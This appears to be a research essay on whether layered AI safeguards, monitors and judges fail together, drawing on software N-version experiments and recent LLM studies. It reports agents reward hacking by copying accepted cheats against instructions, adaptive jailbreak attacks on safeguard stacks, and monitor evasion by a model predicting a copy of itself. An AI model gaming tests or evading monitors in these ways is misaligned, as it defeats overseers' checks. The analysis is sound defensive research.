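Before the assessment, one in five dangerous models is evasive, and the safeguards would fail on dangerous models 20% of the time. Among the dangerous models that the assessment misses, three in five are evasive, and the safeguards fail 30% of the time. The failure rate rises because the assessment catches most of the non-evasive models, which the safeguards handle better, and misses a larger share of the evasive ones. A developer that tested its safeguards on known dangerous models would therefore underestimate how often they fail on the models the assessment missed.

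The network also helps in deciding what to improve. If better tests halved the chance of clearing an ordinary dangerous model, the joint probability for a cleared model would fall only from 3.0% to about 2.8%. Halving the chance of clearing an evasive model would lower it to about 1.9%, even though evasive models are rarer.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a network of this type for a software protection system. The hidden variable is the system's true probability of failure, which affects both whether tests find failures and whether a mathematical check succeeds. They warn that the two results are independent only given the exact probability of failure. Knowing only that it is worse than one in 1,000 is not enough. Knowing only that one of the invented models is "dangerous" is likewise not enough, because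 that label covers two kinds of model that behave differently.

The network has another hidden variable, which is whether the specification is correct. The mathematical check compares the program with the specification, and an error in the specification also makes the testers more likely to judge results by the wrong standard. AI developers may have a similar problem. If capability testers and safeguard testers work from the same list of ways to cause harm, and the list omits one, neither team will look for it. That would make both assessments wrong even if capability had no effect on the safeguards.

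In one plausible example, Littlewood and Wright found that adding a second argument cut the doubt about a safety claim to a third. They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second argument lowered confidence in the claim. They take no position on whether this would happen with real experts and systems, but it is a reason not to assume that a second favourable assessment always increases confidence.

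### Programs built separately

Even with capability fixed, several safeguards may fail on the same requests. Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write programs for the same task. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes, so that the programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of the input. Building two programs separately is like drawing two at random from that population, so on any particular input x they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

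P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Because it can't be negative, multiplying the probabilities never overestimates the risk. The product is correct only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

Two coins illustrate the point. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but when one lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely to apply, so the other is more likely to land tails too.

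The effect can be much larger when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On each of the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.0034% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the other fails 64% of the time, because the first failure means that the input is one of the rare hard ones.

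Adding programs reduces the probability of joint failure less than it would if the programs failed independently. If harm required ten such programs to fail together, the probability would be about 1 in 6,600, whereas independence would give 0.0058¹⁰, or about 4 in 10²³. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap for systems that take a majority vote. Using figures they thought reasonable, in which an average program fails twice in 10,000 uses, they found that it took 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

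For AI safeguards, θ(x) could be the share of the classifiers a developer might have trained that would miss request x. Nearly all of them might miss a request in a rarely used language, whoever built them. Giving the work to separate teams prevents one team from copying another's mistake but doesn't make the request easier to detect.

The model is more useful for explaining dependence than for predicting it. Nobody knows θ(x) for a new task, since finding it would mean building many programs and running them all. The results are also averages over possible programs, so a particular pair might share no failures. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between their actual versions. Knight and Leveson's experiment, described in the next section, shows why. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could capture dependence that varies from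 input to input, which is another reason to be cautious about β and phi.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance between two difficulty functions:

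P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If each method does well where the other does poorly, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all harmful requests are plainly worded and half are disguised, and that a classifier misses 1% of the plain ones and 19% of the disguised ones, or 10% on average. Suppose also that classifiers fail independently within each kind of request. Adding a second classifier with the same weaknesses gives a joint miss rate of 1.81%, compared with 1% if the two failed independently across all requests. If the second classifier instead misses 19% of the plain requests and 1% of the disguised ones, the joint miss rate is 0.19%. Tested separately, either version of the second classifier would have the same 10%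 average miss rate.

Real methods probably won't be such perfect opposites. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they think it reasonable to expect any two methods to differ somewhat. When two methods are equally good on average, using both is expected to do better than using one of them twice. If a developer has three methods and wants five classifiers, any one of which can block a request, the best split, all else being equal, is to build two classifiers with each of two methods and one with the third.

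The benefit of using different methods depends on all else being equal. A very different classifier may be so much worse than the first that adding a second classifier of the first type would be safer. Two weaker classifiers can also make a better pair than the two best ones if their errors overlap less. The guarantee also applies only when a flag from one classifier is enough to block a request. If a system requires flags from two out of three classifiers, using different methods can make the result worse.

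### Attackers who look for what protections share

The discussion so far has assumed that requests arrive in a fixed mix. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply these models to computer security, where an attacker chooses the requests. They argue that defenders still have to reason about likelihoods, because defenders don't know what is coming next even if the attacker does. This was their answer to some security specialists who objected that probability doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

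Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. They recommend measuring each detector separately on each type of attack. If at least one detector is equally good against every attack within a type, and nothing else links the detectors' failures, a defender can multiply the two miss rates for that type and then average over the types. Even if the failures aren't independent, the pair can't miss more attacks of any type than the better detector would miss alone.

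The two classifiers with opposite weaknesses each miss 10% of requests on average, which shows only that at most 10% of requests get past both. Their separate miss rates for plain and disguised requests show that at most 1% of either type gets past both, so the joint miss rate can't exceed 1%. A developer could get this limit from existing tests if it reported the results by type of request.

However, an attacker can change the mix of requests. If all the harmful requests are disguised, the joint miss rate of the two similar classifiers rises from 1.81% to 3.61%, while the rate for the opposite pair stays at 0.19%. Switching helps the attacker only where the protections share a weakness. An attacker could also use a third type of request that both classifiers handle badly, which might be rare in the developer's test set but make up nearly all of a serious attacker's attempts.

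Littlewood and Strigini use the 13 root servers of the Internet's address system to show how much the protection from redundancy depends on the threat. Fires and hardware faults at different sites are close to independent. If each server has a separate password, guessing them all takes an attacker about 13 times as much work as guessing one. But if all the servers share a software flaw, an attacker who finds it can enter them all with little extra effort. Putting the servers in different countries protects against fire but not against this kind of attack.

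They describe three ways to reduce dependence. Designers can separate protections by removing shared power supplies or keeping teams apart, which at best makes the protections' failures independent. They can force diversity by requiring different methods, without knowing exactly which weaknesses will differ. Or they can tailor each layer to be strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. An AI developer could do this by training a classifier on requests that got past the model's refusal training, although attackers would then look for requests that defeat both. Alotaibi and Ahmed directly measure a separate quantity, which is what an attacker achieves against all the layers together.

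### Which alignment techniques could fail together

Measuring failures by type requires a list of types. The theoretical comparison by Dung and Mai, mentioned earlier, provides one for methods of making AI systems safe. Their seven techniques are mostly ways of training a model:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people judge to be good. RLAIF uses an AI model's judgements instead.
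- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and the combined result trains a stronger one.

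In the table, × marks each condition under which Dung and Mai think a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. A dash means they don't consider the condition a problem for the technique, and a question mark means they are unsure.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | – | – | – | ? | – | × | × |
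| Capability becomes extreme or jumps | × | × | × | × | – | ? | – |
| Models learn early to fake good aims | × | × | × | – | × | – | – |
| AI systems collude | – | × | × | × | – | ? | – |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
| Lessons from training generalise dangerously | × | × | × | × | × | – | × |

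Extreme capability is a problem for four of the seven techniques, for similar reasons. People can't give a model accurate feedback on work they don't understand, and a human judge might be unable to follow a debate between systems far more intelligent than any person. Capability is the hidden variable from the network here, since the same increase could make several techniques fail at once.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have almost the same failure conditions. Those listed for RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are identical, and RLHF differs only in being safe from collusion, because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries a high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems but cost much more. Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair because dangerous generalisation is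 the only failure condition listed for both, though nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Of the 21 possible pairs of techniques, 16 share at least one marked condition. The other five all include Scientist AI. This result is fragile because Dung and Mai's explanations don't always match their table. They write that extreme capability is a way for Scientist AI to fail, and that deception and collusion might affect iterated amplification, but the table doesn't mark these conditions for those techniques. If it did, 20 of the 21 pairs would share a condition, and iterated amplification would have four marks instead of two.

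Estimating the joint failure probability requires the probability of each shared condition and the chance that both techniques fail under it. The table contains neither, so counting shared conditions can't provide an estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLHF and RLAIF share five conditions, each with a probability of 1%, and that debate and representation engineering share one with a probability of 30%. If each technique fails half the time under a shared condition, independently of the other, and no two conditions occur together, RLHF and RLAIF fail together from these conditions 1.25% of the time. Debate and representation engineering do so 7.5% of the time, despite sharing fewer conditions.

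The condition about cost also differs in kind from the others. If developers reject Scientist AI because it is too expensive, it was never one of the layers, so the calculation should leave it out rather than count it as a failure in use.

Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a badly trained model. They expect those measures to be valuable partly because they work differently from the seven techniques. Developers can't test that expectation with the table, but they can use it to decide where to start looking for joint failures. A developer that uses RLHF and RLAIF, for example, could check whether the requests that defeat one also defeat the other, and whether the overlap grows as its models become more capable.

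## Experiments on whether programs and AI models fail on the same cases

In N-version programming, people separately write versions of the same critical program. A computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Before 1986, experiments on the method either assumed that the versions fail independently or couldn't test whether they do.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

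Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got different tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

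Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared the program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the figures. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

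The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up the same habits from the same teachers. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

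However, the same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers only in borderline cases. This fault made programs fail together on just eight inputs. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later reported that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs often made both fail on the same input.

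### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before testing. They also said that their own later study had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

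In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA study hadn't tested independence, because it counted identical faults rather than coincident failures. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the NASA study's team.

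Another objection was to counting it as a failure when three versions give three *different* wrong answers, since the voting system can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but less so where there is a safe fallback. Swedish railways, for instance, ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if they disagreed. The objection does not apply to a pair of AI classifiers, because if both miss a harmful request, both have given the same wrong answer, "harmless".

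The critics had a stronger objection about scale. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson accepted these limits and claimed only that the programs' failures were not independent on this problem. They also found that voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and three programs voting failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, three programs voting would have failed about once in a million, based on the programs' individual failure rates.

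### The same specification, given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, systems in which a language model writes and tests code with little human help. They used 23 models and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. They then ran those 48 on a million inputs and, as in 1986, counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

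| Per million inputs | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The AI programs had fewer coincident failures than the students' programs, but their failures were more alike. The 21 AI programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which gives a phi coefficient of 1, and in 87 of the 121 the two programs came from different coding agents. No two of the students' failing programs failed the same number of times, so no two failed on exactly the same inputs.

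This probably explains why voting reduced failures by a factor of only three, compared with about 17 for the students' programs. Voting did protect against the occasional very bad program, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times. But it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group share. Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard their result as the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

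Most of the failures came from one geometric error. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. The experiment can't show whether the models made the circle error because the problem is hard or because they learned from similar data.

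An experiment on one specification also gives only limited support for a general claim. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, 12 models and five languages. On average, about 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

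### Models that give the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

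More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, but whether accuracy or origin mattered more depended on the dataset. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8.

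Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail. It therefore can't supply the conditional probability used in a safeguard calculation. It is more relevant when one model grades another's answers without an answer key, because the grader will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

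Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures how much two models agree beyond what chance would give, accounting for the probability each model gives to each option. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. If two models agree 70% of the time and chance would give 50%, CAPA is 0.4. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

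In a second experiment, nine judge models marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. The correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although their true scores on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%.

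### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these two studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests frontier models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families as judges that choose the better of two answers on the RewardBench benchmark. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, so switching to another company's model did not reduce it. Between a frontier judge and a weaker open-weight one (a model that anyone can download), the correlation was only 0.07. The pattern was less clear on a second dataset, where the frontier judges were barely more accurate than the others and the Gemini judges shared errors about as much as the open-weight ones did.

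A low correlation alone doesn't make the weaker judge a better choice to pair with a frontier judge, because the weaker judge makes more mistakes. Suppose, with invented error rates, that two frontier judges are each wrong 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on 4.8% of cases. Replacing one of them with a judge that is wrong 40% of the time, at a correlation of 0.07, raises that to 5.0%.

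Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar trade-off in 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

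Correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often a larger group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a frontier group were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations had predicted. The gap remained when the group contained only one model per provider. A developer that used pairwise results to estimate the probability that many AI checkers all fail together would probably underestimate it too.

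In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict the trend for more capable models to share more of their errors. This may be partly because the study often compared a strong model with a much weaker one, and two programs that fail very different numbers of tests can't score high on its measure of overlap. I put more weight on the comparisons between models of similar ability, which still suggest that the trend holds, at least on questions with a fixed set of answers.

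### Cheating that spreads by example

Two copies of a model can also fail together because one has seen what the other did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code that tricked the test and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete.

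When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If two teammates cheated independently at the 7% rate, both would cheat in about 1 in 200 tasks. That estimate would be far too low if the second agent can see that the first one's cheat was accepted.

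Vaid also planted cheats in the file, which separates the effect of seeing one from other differences between teams. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's starting rate was so high because telling these agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to prompt many of them to cheat.

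In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and showed each agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating. Across the rounds, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the results from the planted files, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours after the first round. The effect also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

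Using a different model for each agent might not stop this kind of spread, because it comes from what the agents can see. Removing cheats from the shared file might stop it, though Vaid didn't test this. Labelling them as rejected didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% if it came before the cheat had been accepted, but only to 82% if it came afterwards.

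The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study. Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When one model checks another's work

Most of these experiments gave two models the same question, whereas a monitor or reviewer examines something another model has produced. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes testing this directly with the ratio of a checker's miss rate on flaws made by the model it checks to its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means the checker is worse at catching that model's flaws than other flaws. If it misses 30% of that model's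 flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and an ordinary test with flaws from elsewhere would understate its miss rate on that model's flaws by two-thirds.

The type of failure probably matters too, with similarity between a model and its checker being a clearer problem for mistakes than for open rule-breaking. The reviewer that caught 171 of Vaid's 172 cheats was the same model as the agents that wrote them. A model that can't produce a correct method for finding the smallest circle is unlikely to detect the error in another copy's code, but it may easily detect a forbidden trick, even one that it would use itself.

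The programs that failed on circles were not written to evade a checker, and Vaid's agents had no particular reason to hide their rule-breaking from the reviewer. A model that wanted to evade a monitor could look for cases the monitor misses, and it might be able to predict them if the monitor were a copy of itself. In that case, the overlap between two models' ordinary errors could greatly underestimate how often they would fail together. Estimating that risk requires experiments in which a model or a person tries to defeat the checker.

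## Experiments on stacked safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such an experiment on a safeguard stack, a series of safeguards that a harmful request must get past. They used an adaptive adversary, an automated attacker that adjusts its prompts to the safeguards it faces. They first had to define what it means for two safeguards to fail together, because the phrase can refer to three quantities with very different values.

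### Behaviours, inputs and the assembled stack

A tester can attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful behaviours (types of harm that a prompt tries to obtain, such as a scam email) get past each one. Even if scam emails get past both safeguards, the prompt that worked against one may fail against the other.

The tester can instead run both safeguards on the same prompts and count how often both fail. In use, a single request has to get past every layer, so the covariance formula applies to this joint failure rate. But the result depends on where the prompts came from. An adversary facing both safeguards will look for prompts that beat both, and prompts collected by attacking the safeguards one at a time may not include any.

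Testers have to attack the assembled stack to learn what gets past it. The safeguards can also interfere with each other when combined. Some rewrite the prompt or change how the model responds, so the others check inputs that did not appear in their individual tests.

Suppose an adversary attacks two classifiers separately and gets all 100 behaviours it tries past each one, but every prompt it found for one classifier fails against the other. The overlap is then complete for behaviours and zero for those prompts. If the classifiers are stacked, the adversary might get anywhere from none to all 100 of the behaviours past both, depending on whether any prompts beat both and how hard they are to find.

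### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed protected two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 refuses harmful requests much more readily than Vicuna. Two of the seven safeguards were statistical filters for unnatural text, and two were probes that read the model's internal activity. The others were a guard model (a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges), an instruction that primes the model to refuse, and a program that runs several altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the responses. The adversary tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours, starting afresh three times, and another language model graded the responses.

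With no safeguard, the adversary obtained 74% of the behaviours from Vicuna. The guard model cut that to 3% and the majority program to 65%. Each of the other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%, which is no measurable protection. One of those five, a statistical filter, had blocked every prompt in a fixed set of attacks, so its strength depended entirely on the attacker. The guard model's strength also depended on the attacker, though less so, since a second adaptive adversary with about a thirtieth of the search budget got 19% of the behaviours past it.

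For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the phi coefficient between the behaviours that got past one and those that got past the other. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. A developer who saw only those figures would probably conclude that the safeguards share weaknesses.

However, the adversary would elicit many of the same behaviours in two separate runs even if the model had no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate runs of the attack on unprotected Vicuna and found an average phi of 0.620 between runs. No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that baseline. The highest phi for any pair exceeded it by 0.026, while the three estimates averaged to produce the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

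This means the experiment can't attribute the overlap to anything that two safeguards have in common. The safeguards still aren't independent, since a phi of 0.6 is far from zero. The pairs that included the guard model had a phi between 0.01 and 0.11, but that isn't good evidence of independence, because the guard model let so little through that there was hardly any variation to correlate.

The finding holds up fairly well on Vicuna. One of the researchers relabelled some of the responses by hand, which lowered the baseline to 0.594. After relabelling, no pair without the guard model exceeded the baseline. With the second adversary, the baseline was much lower, at 0.296, and the highest pair exceeded it by only 0.030. The comparison failed on Llama 2, where the adversary succeeded on only about 15 behaviours in 100 and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

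The test on shared inputs also needed a comparison with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts from the earlier attacks on Vicuna. One filter and one probe blocked none of them, so both reproduced the results of the unprotected model. Their phi was therefore exactly 1, which could be mistaken for perfect dependence.

A safeguard can also block many prompts but add little protection. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 prompts, yet the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard (phi = 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Its 64% block rate therefore mostly reflects how weak those prompts were.

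### Estimates from separate tests

An evaluator who has tested the layers of a stack only one at a time can still combine the results into an estimate for the whole stack. The estimated attack success rate is the share of harmful behaviours that got past every layer when the adversary attacked each layer separately. The estimated false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that at least one layer refuses when used alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared both estimates with results from the assembled stack. They left the guard model out of the attacks because it blocked too much for the comparison to be informative.

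| | Composed estimate | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours that got through six layers, Vicuna | 47% | 57% |
| Harmful behaviours that got through six layers, Llama 2 | 1% | 6% |
| Harmless requests that seven layers refused, Vicuna | 60% | 83% |

The composed estimate was too favourable every time. Multiplying the six separate success rates for Vicuna would have given a far less accurate estimate, 14%, partly because each rate already includes the model's own resistance to the attack, so multiplying them counts that resistance six times.

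Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap in harmful behaviours to interactions between the safeguards, but chance probably accounts for some of it. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with a 74% success rate and a phi of 0.620 between them, would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviours. Anyone who treated them as tests of two separate layers would predict that 67% of behaviours get through, when the true figure is 74%. The gaps for the four two-layer stacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked were 7 to 9 points, about what this effect alone would produce.

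In an earlier version of the study, the error was in the opposite direction. The composed estimate for six layers was 19%, but the adversary got nothing past the assembled stack. This showed only that the search hadn't found a prompt that worked. A composed estimate can therefore look too high or too low depending on how well the adversary searches.

Chance can't explain the gap in false refusals, because no adversary was involved and all three runs gave the same result. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one layer running alone. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model generates, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately.

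Dependence between layers helps limit false refusals. At least one layer refused 60% of harmless requests, compared with the 81% expected if the layers had refused independently, because they tended to refuse the same ones. But interactions between the layers more than cancelled this advantage. The assembled stack refused 398 of 400 requests on a benchmark of harmless requests that models often refuse.

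Stacking correlated layers reduced the harm on Vicuna slightly. The six-layer stack let through 57% of behaviours, compared with 65% for its best single layer. No two-layer stack did better than the stronger of its two layers. On Llama 2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% and the best single layer 5.3%, so stacking did not help.

### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures with much newer models and no adversary. The study tested five layers of safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One layer was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The other four were language models acting as judges (three Claude models from Anthropic and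 GPT-5.5 from OpenAI). Every layer assessed the same actions, so the study measures failures on shared inputs.

Of the 560 dangerous actions, the rules missed 13.4% and the Claude Opus judge missed 10.5%. If those failures were independent, both layers would miss 1.4% of the actions. Both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. Claude Haiku, another of the judges, also missed 10.5%. If Opus and Haiku failed independently, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

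Opus missed 59 actions. The rules missed 7 of those (12%), which is close to their usual miss rate. Haiku missed 29 of them (49%), nearly five times its usual rate.

Adding Haiku to Opus was still worthwhile because it halved the share of dangerous actions that got through. If the two had failed independently, that share would have fallen by a factor of more than nine.

### How many layers a stack is worth

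Yang expresses this loss as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. Suppose a stack's layers miss a typical share g of dangerous actions, where g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. (For two layers, it is the square root of the product of the two rates.) If n layers with that miss rate failed independently, they would all miss a share gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate that the tester observed and solving for n gives

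n = ln(observed joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For Opus and Haiku, g is 0.105 because their miss rates are the same, and the observed joint miss rate is 0.052. Then

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.32,

so the two judges are worth about one and a third independent layers. For Opus and the rules, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, which gives 2.06. The figure is slightly above 2 because they missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

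The score n is lowest when one layer's misses all lie within the other's, so that the joint miss rate equals the lower of the two separate rates. This minimum is 1 if the two rates are equal and higher if they differ. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the dangerous actions. Paired with a judge that misses 10%, the list would score about 1.88 even if it caught nothing that the judge missed, so its actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are weak evidence of independence. Yang reports the minimum beside every score.

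Pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and the main rule list paired with a judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13. All four judges together were equivalent to 1.79 layers. Yang also collected verdicts from a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and pairing this model with each of the other judges gave scores between 1.31 and 1.43. As in the experiments on models that judge answers, using a model from a different company did little to make errors independent.

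The results support a contrast between rules and judges more clearly than they support independence between the two. Most of the rule scores are based on only 7 to 10 joint misses, and the one for GPT-5.5 is based on 2. Within each of the three sets of actions, the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of pair overlapped. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang also planned a test of whether the association between the rules and each judge was small enough to count as independence, and no pair passed it.

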